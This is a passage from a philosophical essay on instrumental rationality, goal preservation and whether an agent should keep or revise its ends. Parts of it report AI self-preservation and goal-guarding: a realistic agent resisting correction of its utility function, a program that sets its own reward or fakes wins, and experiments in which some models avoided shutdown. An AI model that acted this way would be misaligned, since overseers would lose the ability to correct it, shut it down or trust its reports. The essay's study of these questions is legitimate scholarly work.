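MacIntosh's test also adds a ground for criticising preferences to those Hume allowed. Hume found no fault in the reasoning of a man who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratch on his finger. But if the man's neighbours can see that he has this preference and will tie him up with rough rope because of it, the preference will get his finger scratched, and by his own standard he should be rid of it. In *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality*, MacIntosh (1998) goes further and claims that a preference can be a reason for action only if having it makes its object more likely. Even so, if nobody else reacts to the man's preference, he has no reason under the test to change it.

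On MacIntosh's view, the old values lose their authority after a revision, and the new ones become the standard for any later change. A series of changes can therefore lead somewhere that the original values would have condemned. Suppose the teenager who wanted acceptance does come to value his independence. A few years later he notices that he would be more independent if he didn't enjoy company, so he trains himself not to. Each change served the values he had at the time, but he has ended up alone, which is what he originally wanted to avoid. When he considered the first change, he could have counted the risk of the second against it, but by the time he considers the second, he no longer cares about being accepted.

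## Whether having a goal is a reason to keep it

The teenager who wanted acceptance ended up alone because he had stopped caring about it. If he had foreseen this at the start, he would have had a reason to make sure he kept wanting it. In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still working towards it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) about *goal preservation*, which means acting so that one's future self keeps one's present terminal values.

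Both men were writing about artificial intelligence, but the argument assumes only that an agent has terminal values and pursues them effectively, so if it works for machines, it should also work for people. Bostrom claims that goal preservation is useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, which leaves room for exceptions. He also limits the claim to final goals, since instrumental ones should change with new information.

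Omohundro called goal preservation a basic "drive". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, he says, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an agent can protect its goal without feeling attached to it, as long as it sees what would follow from losing it.

An agent's reason to keep a goal is stronger the more her own efforts raise the chance of achieving it. Suppose a woman wants a local wood to survive, and saving it will take a ten-year campaign. Suppose also that the chance of success is 0.5 if she goes on caring and 0.2 if she loses interest and others carry on without her. If the wood's survival is worth 1 to her, keeping her concern for it is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. She should turn down a job that would certainly make her lose interest, unless the job is worth more than 0.3 by her present values. But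 if a hundred other people would campaign just as well without her, she has almost no reason to protect her concern.

Bostrom argues that a software agent that can copy itself and swap memories need not care much whether a particular copy survives, as long as something with the same final goals continues to exist. He thinks survival seems more fundamental to humans only because it is usually one of their final goals.

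In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumentally rational agents would do if their basic desires were selected at random. He finds that they would still be biased towards keeping those desires. This supports Bostrom, although a bias is weaker than a universal rule.

### Which utility function to sum by

Losing a goal counts as a loss only if the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out how much depends on this. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses what to do in the world and also which utility function to have from then on. They judge its performance by the utility function it started with, and compare three kinds of agent:

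- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present utility function, but predicts its future acts as though changing itself would make no difference to them.
- A *realistic* agent also scores every step by its present utility function, and correctly predicts how a changed self would act.

In slightly simplified notation, with t for the present step, u with a subscript for the function held at a given step, h for what has happened so far and γ for a discount on later steps, the hedonistic and realistic agents maximise

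$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = E\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_k(h_k)\Big], \qquad V_{\text{realistic}} = E\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The only visible difference is the subscript on u, but it can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose a machine values paperclips at 1 each and will run for two days. If it keeps this goal, it makes 10 paperclips each day. Alternatively, it can agree to have its goal changed overnight to baking cakes. In return it gets extra wire and makes 12 paperclips today, but tomorrow it will make 30 cakes, which it will then value at 1 each, and no paperclips. Ignoring the discount, the three agents calculate as follows:

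| | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 12 + 0 = 12 | Keep |
| Hedonistic | 10 + 10 = 20 | 12 + 30 = 42 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 10 + 10 = 20 | 12 + 10 = 22 | Switch |

The ignorant agent expects 22 paperclips and gets 12, because it assumes that a machine that values cakes will keep making paperclips. Without the extra wire, it would expect 20 whether or not it changed its goal, and might change it by accident. The hedonistic agent predicts the outcome correctly, but its total of 42 adds paperclips to cakes. Neither of its utility functions would give that total, since today's gives 12 and tomorrow's gives 30.

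Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives the highest possible score, 1, to everything that could happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest total possible. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself unintentionally. A realistic agent may rewrite itself, but the new version will act just as well by the original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. For example, it might adopt faster code but not a different goal.

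The paper's example is a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that permanently sets its own utility to 1. A hedonistic program would use the command, and might then act only to prevent anyone from undoing the change. A realistic program would predict that its future self would have no reason to play well, so it would leave its goal alone. The theorem doesn't rule out a realistic program tampering with the chessboard software to report false wins, since that changes the program's evidence without changing its goal.

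Someone who reasons "I won't mind once I've changed" is summing as the hedonistic agent does, which is tempting even though that agent may seem foolish. MacIntosh sided with the realistic agent when he denied that the leader of the nuclear power could solve her problem by coming to like being attacked.

Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If the designers gave such an agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function, because the correction is a loss by the function it has now. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value has a similar reason to stop itself from learning.

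### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality. He also holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so he can't assume that an intelligent agent will find its goal worth keeping. The case against him runs roughly as follows:

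1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. An agent therefore violates means-rationality only if, at some time, it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has at that time.
3. Up to the time when an agent abandons a goal, it need not have failed to take any means that the goal required.
4. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so means-rationality no longer requires it to take means to that goal.
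5. An agent can therefore abandon a goal without violating means-rationality at any time.

One example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so she never declines cake while she has the goal.

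This conclusion is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and with every rational agent preserving its goals. But Bostrom wanted to predict what very unfamiliar agents would do from their skill at reasoning about means. If means-rationality permits an agent either to keep its goal or to drop it, he needs some further fact about the agent to predict which it will do.

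### Marian and the button

The third premise is the most doubtful. Critics attack it with a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue and leaves it half painted, so she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has.

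The critics reply that Marian was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue, and pressing the button was necessary for that.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and agree that it is normally irrational for someone to ensure today that she will lack the means she needs tomorrow. But they make an exception when the means she will lack is the goal itself. In that case, she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

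It is hard to see why the goal should be an exception. Means-rationality is about taking necessary means, and someone can neglect a means long before the resulting failure, or not be there when it happens. Suppose Marian had sold her only brush on the first day while still wanting the wall blue. Her mistake would have been selling the brush, even if she had unexpectedly died that night and never had the chance to fail. If selling the brush was irrational on the first day, refusing to press the button seems irrational for the same reason.

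Marian's case also differs from Ronya's. Throughout the first day, Marian is means-end incoherent, like the shopper who wouldn't get on her bike. She could become coherent by pressing the button, but also by giving up the wall immediately. Ronya gives up her goal at once. If means-rationality is only a matter of coherence, Marian violates it but Ronya doesn't, and Southan and colleagues are right that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality.

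An agent that maximises expected utility has to meet a stricter standard. It must evaluate dropping a goal as it would any other act, using the utility function it has when it makes the choice. In the paperclip example, switching to cakes scores 12 and keeping the goal scores 20, so the machine should keep the goal. It wouldn't regret the switch afterwards, but that doesn't raise the score for switching, because its current utility function counts only paperclips.

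The timing argument could also fail because, on Sergio Tenenbaum's view, discussed in Andreou (2023), someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose a man means to write a book, and on each day for ten years he reasonably decides that one more day off will make no difference. His conduct over the ten years is a mistake even though no single day's decision is. This idea gives less support to criticism of Ronya, because the man wanted to write the book throughout, while she stopped wanting the cake. A critic would still have to explain why the goal she had on Monday should govern what she does on Tuesday.

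### What having a goal involves

That explanation depends on what the agent's goal is like. A woman who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it by then. If she loses interest at noon, nothing has gone wrong, and she had no reason that morning to prevent it. A father saving for his daughter's education wants her to have it whether or not he still cares in ten years. He would have a strong reason to refuse a drug that would make him stop caring. If he couldn't refuse it, he should first put the money out of his own reach.

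Bostrom's argument works for the father but not for the swimmer. Ronya's goal is probably like the swimmer's, since few people want to eat cake later if they will no longer want it then, and this may be why the example is persuasive. Marian's goal could be of either kind, since she may want the wall blue only for as long as she likes blue.

A goal's time frame matters too. A machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist now has no reason to protect its goal, but one that cares about how many will ever exist does, because its future self could make more.

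Southan and colleagues can therefore reply that Bostrom's argument was meant to cover agents unlike human beings, and that we can't assume all such agents will have goals like the father's. Their critics can answer that a goal is partly a tendency to do what would achieve it. A man who says his goal is to finish a report but would do nothing to avoid forgetting about it hardly has that goal. This answer is right about ambitious goals that take years to achieve, but it applies less well to the swimmer, who does want to swim and will pack her towel.

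Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that maximises paperclip production and starts to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deciding, its only standard is still paperclips, so it compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it nearly always keeps the one it has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't get past this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal by some deeper standard.

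This answer makes the argument safer but less informative. If any machine that leaves paperclips for a worthier goal was never a paperclip maximiser, then we can't tell from a machine's record of making paperclips whether it will preserve its goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" for realistic agents to do well by their original utility function. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual conclusion that an agent purely fixated on maximising a utility function, and intelligent enough to predict the effects of altering it, would never choose to alter it. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumed fixation, and which real agents are fixated in this way is still an open question.

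Humans are only partly like this. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. Someone deciding to have a child may also predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, though she doesn't particularly like children now. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or may want the experiences and role of a parent, which bring the new value with them. On either explanation, her present values favour the change. She may also, like the swimmer, not mind what she will value later.

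### When giving up a goal serves it

Even an agent with goals like the father's will sometimes do best by changing them. If keeping a goal affected the world only through the agent's own choices, a perfect reasoner would have no reason to change it, because a future self with the same values would choose at least as well, by the agent's present values, as one with different values. Changing can be better only when *having* the goal has another effect, or when the agent is too weak or careless to pursue it well.

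The theorem about realistic agents excludes such effects by assumption. Everitt and colleagues suppose that an agent's self-modifications don't affect what it observes, and that its utility function doesn't take them into account. Other agents in their model therefore can't read its goals and treat it accordingly.

Bostrom lists four situations where the exclusion fails. In the most familiar, others can see an agent's goals and may refuse to deal with it, so the agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others check that it has done so. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the same exception, and MacIntosh's case for changing one's ends to influence other people is a more detailed version of it. Second, others may simply care what goals the agent has, and reward or punish it for them. Third, the agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming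 someone motivated by compassion.

In Bostrom's fourth situation, which involves no other agents, storing and consulting a goal can use resources, and some goals almost never matter. Suppose a machine has a preference about how to treat visitors from other planets. It estimates a 0.001 chance of meeting any, and the preference would be worth 50 to it if it did. The expected value of keeping the preference is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. If the machine loses work worth 0.2 on other goals by storing the preference, it should delete it.

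In a more dramatic case from Häggström, a stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt that goal. The stronger machine can read the maximiser's source code, so pretending to obey won't work. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger machine will make 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after them. Obeying would result in more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

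The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so serves that goal. It should still compare how many paperclips it can expect from accepting and from refusing. If it thought it had one chance in a hundred of escaping, and would then make 10²⁰ paperclips, refusing would be worth 10¹⁸ paperclips in expectation, and it should refuse. It also needs to be sure before it changes that its kidnapper will keep the promise, because once it cares only about ecosystems, it won't object if the kidnapper melts the heap down.

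Häggström notes that the maximiser would obey under both causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not under functional decision theory. Part of the case for functional decision theory is that its followers, like the threat-ignorer on Parfit's island, would be poor targets for blackmail.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, and that something that serves one of them needn't serve the whole set. He makes the point about self-preservation, which could conflict with a goal such as respecting what people want, but it applies to goal preservation too. Suppose a man wants both to win chess tournaments and to be good company for his family. Measured by his present values, keeping his chess ambition would give him 6 units from chess and 2 from family life, because he would brood over lost games at dinner. Losing it would give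 him 1 unit from chess and 8 from family life. The totals are 8 and 9, so he should let the ambition go, although keeping it would serve the ambition itself.

If he could keep the ambition without brooding, he would have no such reason, because he could play less chess whenever his family mattered more. To know whether an agent should keep a goal, we therefore need to know its other goals, how much each matters to it, and how having this one affects the rest of its life.

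### Evidence from language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences with this structure. They asked models to choose between pairs of situations, some of which were intermediate states that could lead to others. They then checked whether each model's preferences over the intermediate states matched those implied by its preferences over outcomes. The match was closer in larger models, which is evidence that these models value some things as means, as the brother in Yudkowsky's example valued penicillin. The result doesn't settle whether a model would judge a change in its own goals by its present goals.

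Thorstad reviews experiments on the related question of whether models resist shutdown. In one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to keep working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

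A model that keeps working instead of allowing a shutdown may be protecting its ability to finish the task, as the instrumental argument predicts, or it may be unsure which instruction takes priority. A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind lends some support to the second explanation. When they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared.

Some models also reason, during training, about how it will shape their later goals.

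## Whether the reasoning needs an objective right and wrong

The chess player with a family should let his ambition go, and the translator should stop watching her phone. Someone who thinks nothing is objectively right or wrong may wonder what "should" means here.

Take a man who hates his former business partner. He owns a furniture workshop and wants it to survive, but he spends his evenings on lawsuits and turns away customers who also buy from the partner. A friend who tells him to get over it could be making any of three claims:

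- The *factual claim* is that his hatred makes the workshop less likely to survive.
- The *hypothetical imperative* is that he ought to get rid of the hatred, given that he wants the workshop to survive. It is an "ought" that applies to him only because of an end he has.
- The *claim about authority* is that this "ought" gives him a genuine reason, so that he would be making a mistake if he understood it and ignored it.

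Suppose the workshop has a 0.7 chance of lasting ten years if he gets over his hatred, and a 0.4 chance if he doesn't. (All the figures about him are invented.) Whether this is true depends on customers, legal bills and the hours in his day. A competitor who wanted the workshop to close could accept the same figures and conclude that the hatred was worth encouraging. People can therefore agree on the factual claim whatever they believe about morality. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's view, likewise treats what would achieve an end as a theoretical question about what is the case.

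O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, rejects this picture, arguing that a person's reasons for acting help determine what counts as a means to his end. For example, the owner could keep the business going by turning the workshop into a warehouse, but whether that is a means to what he wants depends on why he wants the workshop to survive. This argument is a good reason to describe his end carefully before estimating any chances. On this view, the factual claim depends on how he sees his end, but it still doesn't depend on a moral truth.

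The dispute is therefore about the "ought" and its authority.

### Foot on morality and etiquette

Kant contrasted hypothetical imperatives with categorical ones, which apply to people regardless of what they want. Suppose a woman advises a traveller to take a certain train because she thinks he is going home. She withdraws the advice if he says he is going elsewhere. But if she tells him not to rob the other passengers, she doesn't take it back when he says he wants to rob them. Many philosophers have concluded that morality gives everyone reasons to act, including people who don't care about it.

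Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), denied that this follows. By the rules of etiquette, someone should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take it back after learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet we don't think people who care nothing for etiquette or the club must have a reason to comply. An "ought" can therefore apply to someone regardless of his desires without giving him a reason to act. Anyone who thinks the moral "ought" always gives a reason has to explain how it differs from the "ought" of etiquette.

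Foot found no good explanation of why a man who rejects morality would still have reason to follow it. Some philosophers call him inconsistent, but he would be inconsistent only if he had accepted the rules he breaks. Others say that people simply *have to* do what morality requires. Foot suspected that this expresses a feeling left by strict moral teaching, much as someone can feel that he is falling when he isn't moving. She concluded that a man who rejects morality can be a villain without being inconsistent. He needn't be irrational either, because an irrational action in some way defeats the person's own purposes.

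The workshop owner's friend is applying this last standard. A thoroughly decent man can fail it and a villain can meet it.

Kant's followers object that someone who acts well only because it serves his desires isn't really good. Foot replied that Kant took every motive except respect for the moral law to be a desire for one's own pleasure. But a person can also want others' suffering to end, and someone who helps for that reason has the motive charity calls for. If everyone stopped caring, morality would give them no reason to act, but Foot thought people worried too much about this. Her example was the citizens of Leningrad, who held out through the siege although only their shared devotion to the city kept the Germans out.

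Foot later abandoned this view of morality. Her argument also raises a question about her own standard, because a man who can ask why he should care about etiquette can also ask why he should care if he defeats his own purposes. Foot assumed that defeating one's own purposes is a real failing, and critics of instrumentalism ask what makes it one.

### Error theorists who keep the hypothetical "ought"

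Foot could accept that murder is wrong and still deny that everyone has a reason to care. *Moral error theorists* hold that nothing is morally wrong, because moral judgements attribute a property that nothing has. Richard Joyce's argument in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) has two main premises:

1. If someone has a moral obligation, then by the very meaning of the term he has a reason to act on it whatever his preferences are.
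2. Nobody has reasons of that kind, because what a person has reason to do depends on his preferences.

It follows that there are no moral obligations, but the second premise does not rule out hypothetical imperatives. Joyce uses them to decide what to do about moral language. He recommends treating morality as a useful fiction, since thinking of an act as something that *must* be done helps people resist temptations they would regret giving in to.

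In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, Matt Lutz considers Errol, who has just completed a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel is watching a news report about a murderer and asks him to agree that it is awful. Lutz compares Errol's options by goals that nearly everyone has, such as believing what is true and getting along with friends:

- If Errol keeps his moral beliefs for everyday use, he believes things that he also thinks are false.
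- If he gives up moral thought and talk altogether, he may lose Rachel's friendship, along with a check on impulses that would harm him in the long run.
- If he plays along with morality as fans play along with Sherlock Holmes, he lets something he doesn't believe govern how he acts.

Lutz favours a further option, which is to give up the moral beliefs and rely on one's own attitudes and policies instead. He reaches this conclusion through the same kind of comparison as the one between revenge and forgiveness, without assuming that any option is morally right.

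Lutz assumes, without defending it, that someone can coherently reject moral "oughts" while keeping instrumental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jean Hampton and Russ Shafer-Landau challenge this assumption. If a categorical "ought" seems too strange to belong to the world that science describes, it isn't clear that a hypothetical one is any less strange.

### Can the instrumental principle stand alone?

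Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, argues that nothing can require people to pursue their ends effectively unless something also requires them to have certain ends. Her case against Hume's followers goes roughly like this:

1. A principle can guide someone only if he could violate it.
2. If a man's ends are just whatever he actually pursues, he can't violate the principle that he ought to take the means to his ends.
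3. To criticise him, we must therefore distinguish his ends from what he pursues, perhaps by saying that he "really wants" the workshop to survive even while he is drafting another lawsuit.
4. We must then add that he ought to pursue what he really wants when something else tempts him.
5. That is no longer just a principle about means, because it gives some of his wants authority over his conduct.

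Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends Hume's followers. He agrees that a principle nobody could break would be idle, and compares it to the commands of a king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. Nobody disobeys the king, but he has no power over anyone, because he commands only what is going to happen anyway. When the prince can't help yawning, the king orders him to yawn, and when the prince then finds he can't yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not.

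Hubin thinks that instrumentalists can easily avoid this. Suppose Amelia keeps making remarks that start quarrels with her overbearing mother. She doesn't want the quarrels, and she values a healthy relationship with her mother for its own sake. Her ends are the things she values for their own sake, and her conduct frustrates them, so she can violate the instrumental principle.

Korsgaard can still ask why Amelia's values should have any authority. Hubin sets out the difficulty as three claims that together imply that practical reason recommends nothing:

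- Practical reason recommends only what serves a person's ends.
- Ends can't give reasons for the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Nothing makes an ultimate end rational or irrational in itself.

Hubin denies that ends need reasons behind them, and he uses the philosophy of law to explain why. A parking rule may be valid because a council passed it under powers that a legislature granted. If we keep asking what makes each rule valid, we reach a basic rule that people in the society simply accept. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that this basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, because it determines what validity means in that legal system. Similarly, the metre bar in Paris defined the metre, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct.

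In the same way, Hubin says, a person's ultimate ends are brute facts about her psychology. Being *rationally advisable* for her is the same thing as being suitably related to those facts, so no further principle is needed to give her ends authority. This also answers the charge that a hypothetical "ought" is mysterious, since such an "ought" describes a relation between an act and what someone values.

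The answer works because Hubin claims so little for the "ought". When he calls an act rationally advisable, he is assessing it from the agent's point of view, not recommending it. He says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. He also doesn't claim to refute someone who doesn't care what would serve his own ends. Korsgaard wanted an explanation of why we *must* take the means to our ends, and Hubin has given up that "must". But the workshop's owner may not need it, because he already cares about the workshop and his friend is only pointing out how the hatred affects it.

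Warren Quinn doubted that desires could supply reasons even in a modest sense. He imagined having a strange disposition to turn on any radio he saw was off, and could not see how this gave him any reason to do so. Hubin replies that valuing something involves more than a disposition to act, since people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. But he expects Quinn to remain unsatisfied even if the disposition comes with feelings, such as pleasure when radios are on and regret about the ones he misses. Someone who still sees no reason here probably thinks that there must be something *good* about a radio's being on, and Hubin has no argument that would persuade them otherwise.

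Korsgaard's own explanation is that willing an end means committing oneself to taking the means to it. If the owner wills the workshop's survival and then does nothing for it, he falls short of a law he has given himself. An objection in the encyclopedia is that people sometimes pursue an end without seeing any good in it or reason for it, and they can still pursue it well or badly. Korsgaard also argues that if idleness or depression always stopped someone from pursuing his ends, he would have no will of his own. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what is wrong when they stop him only once.

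Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* questions whether the norm Korsgaard tries to explain exists. Finlay argues that a satisfactory version of it would have to meet two conditions, which he calls reasonable expectation and possible violation, and that every version fails at least one. If he is right, someone can accept instrumental reasons without first accepting a rule of pure reason, and Korsgaard can't use such a rule to argue for other rules.

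Even if Korsgaard is right that some ends are required, it takes further argument to show that they are *moral* ends. A required end could be, for example, to care about one's own future.

### A madman with a bad temper

The encyclopedia describes a madman who wants nuclear war more than anything else and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. On a *desire-based theory*, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires for things wanted for their own sake, so the madman ought to press the button. On a *value-based theory*, the ends he has reason to pursue depend on what is really valuable, so presumably he has no reason to press it.

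Suppose the madman also has a violent temper, which leads his superiors to keep him out of the control room. By his own standards, the temper is a terrible disposition.

| | Desire-based theory | Value-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Does his temper make it harder for him to start a war? | Yes | Yes |
| Does getting rid of it fit his aims and beliefs? | Yes | Yes |
| Does he have a reason to get rid of it so that he can start a war? | Yes | No |

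The two theories agree about the workshop if its survival is worth having. On the value-based theory, the owner then has reason to give up his hatred because it threatens something valuable. This reasoning relies on objective value but not on any claim about right and wrong, since a livelihood or the pleasure of making good chairs can be valuable without being a duty.

The case for the value-based theory is that few people can believe the madman has a reason to press the button, let alone that he ought to. Desire-based theorists can best reply, using Hubin's distinction, that pressing the button is advisable from the madman's point of view and that everybody else has excellent reasons to stop him. Some of the disagreement may then be about the word "reason", but a real disagreement remains over whether a well-informed and coherent madman would be making a *mistake*. A value-based theorist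 who says he would has to explain what makes some things valuable regardless of what anyone wants, and how people could know it.

### If nothing matters

Someone might accept that reasons require objective value but conclude that there is no such value. Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* takes this possibility seriously. The position has two premises, that nothing matters objectively and that to matter just is to matter objectively. Philosophers have given strong arguments for each premise, although few accept both.

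Kahane argues that despairing because nothing matters would be muddled. If nothing is good or bad, it can't be bad that nothing matters, and nobody has a reason to be upset about it. But nobody has a reason to carry on as before either. Joyce could recommend keeping moral talk because it was useful, but someone who thinks nothing matters can't say that usefulness matters.

The hypothetical imperative might also fail. On some accounts, we have no reason to take the means to a worthless end, and here every end would be worthless. Kahane separates this from the psychological question of whether people would still intelligently pursue what they cared about, and he is willing to assume they would. The owner might go on caring about his workshop, see that the lawsuits were ruining it and stop suing, even if it was never true that he *ought* to.

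Kahane doubts that they would go on caring. Someone who becomes convinced that there are no witches stops believing that a particular woman is a witch. Likewise, someone who really believed that nothing matters would stop believing that suffering matters, and Kahane thinks their concern about it would then probably fade. He notes that this psychological prediction depends on how people's concerns relate to their beliefs about value. The prediction is more plausible for an ambition that someone has because they think it worthwhile than for hunger or a parent's love.

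The argument also applies only to a person who thinks *nothing* matters. Someone who rejects objective moral duties can still believe his workshop is worth saving.

### Doubts about coherence and competence

Other critics doubt that people have any reason to make their means and ends fit together. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan writes that Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth. According to Sylvan, Raz's objections turned out to be examples of wider doubts about coherence that Niko Kolodny and John Broome explored.

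The student who could pass only by cheating didn't have to cheat to be coherent, since she could give up on passing. Likewise, a rule of coherence doesn't require the workshop's owner to give up his hatred, because he could give up on the workshop instead.

It is also hard to say why anyone should obey the rule. A tendency to be coherent may be useful overall, but as Parfit insisted against Gauthier, a reason to have a disposition isn't necessarily a reason to act on it every time. Kolodny doubts that the tendency is useful even overall, because people can become coherent by dropping the attitude they had most reason to keep. Jonathan Way answers that anyone who intends an end but not the necessary means wastes effort monitoring their progress towards something they won't achieve. Michael Bratman answers that every such failure is a failure to govern oneself, and that we have reason to govern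 ourselves. Bratman's answer covers every occasion, but someone who rejects objective reasons will ask where the reason to govern ourselves comes from.

An example from Broome makes the doubts seem far-fetched. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he forms the intention to go through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. Something has clearly gone wrong, but we can say what it is without mentioning a duty to be coherent, because he wants to live and is about to die. The owner's friend can likewise talk about the workshop without mentioning coherence.

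Sylvan thinks that much of what philosophers call instrumental reasoning is not instrumental. Knocking before entering someone's room is a way of respecting her privacy, not a means to it, just as holding one's tongue at night was a way of being civil. This affects how we should judge some dispositions. Suppose the owner cares less about the workshop's survival than about being loyal to the people who work there. His friend should then ask whether a loyal employer would spend the wages fund on lawsuits, which can't be settled by estimating the workshop's chances.

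In *Practical Nihilism*, Millgram raises a different doubt. He argues that people are so bad at working out what to do that they don't really know what doing it well would look like. For centuries physicians confidently prescribed treatments that didn't work. More recently, surgeons treated fractured bones by injecting them with cement. Even after two careful studies found this no better than a placebo, some surgeons told a conference that they had seen it relieve the pain of patient after patient. Millgram thinks that doctors improved when they learned to count their successes and failures, but that counting is much harder in most of life.

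Millgram also uses this view against Korsgaard. On his reading, she argues that accepting only hypothetical imperatives is an unstable position, because any argument for accepting them also supports accepting categorical ones, and any argument against categorical imperatives also counts against hypothetical ones. This supports accepting categorical imperatives only if we can't give up both kinds, and Millgram thinks we can.

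Millgram's doubt is the most troubling of these in practice, because it threatens the factual claim as well as the "ought". The friend's figures of 0.7 and 0.4 may be no more reliable than a physician's faith in bleeding. The vengeful woman had the same difficulty, because she couldn't observe the slights she had deterred. But the surgeons' mistake was discovered because somebody counted, and ordinary people can sometimes count too, as the translator did with her 30 enquiries. Millgram's examples are therefore a good reason to trust judgements like the translator's more than a friend's impressions. They give no advantage to believers in objective morality, who also have to work out what their acts will lead to.

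### Talking to someone who denies objective morality

Suppose the owner tells his friend that there is no objective right and wrong, so nobody can tell him that his hatred is bad. The friend can agree that there is no objective right and wrong, and so that the hatred breaks no moral law, but it is still causing the workshop to close. The lack of a moral objection doesn't count in the hatred's favour either.

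Yudkowsky separates disputes about the consequences of an act from disputes about terminal values. The two sides in his gun-ban example might want the same things and disagree only about what the ban would do, in which case evidence could in principle settle their argument. To find out which kind of dispute they have, they can suppose the facts are settled and ask whether they would still disagree. If they would, they probably give safety and freedom different weights, and more crime figures won't help.

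Suppose the owner values the workshop's survival at 100 and his former partner's ruin at 50. His hatred lowers the workshop's chance of survival from 0.7 to 0.4, so he loses 0.3 × 100 = 30. The lawsuits raise the chance of the partner's ruin by 0.2, so he gains 0.2 × 50 = 10. Overall, the hatred leaves him 20 worse off by his own values.

He might reply that the lawsuits aren't driving customers away. That is a dispute about consequences, and they can check the order book. Or he might reply that he no longer cares about the workshop. Then the friend has to find something else he cares about that the hatred damages, such as his sleep or his marriage.

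Or he might say that he wants the partner ruined for its own sake, and wants it so much that he would gladly lose the workshop. The hatred loses him 30, so it breaks even if the partner's ruin is worth 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 to him. If the ruin is worth 200, the hatred gains him 40. Angry people exaggerate, so the friend can check that he means it. She can ask him to picture the empty workshop, or the morning after the partner goes bankrupt, to see whether he still wants the same thing. But if he has the facts right and willingly accepts the loss, she can't show by this method that he has made a mistake.

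She can still think him cruel, refuse to help and warn the partner. If she believes in objective value, she can also tell him that another man's ruin isn't worth wanting. That may be true, but it relies on a premise he rejects, so she would first have to persuade him of it.

### Whether one's own future is special

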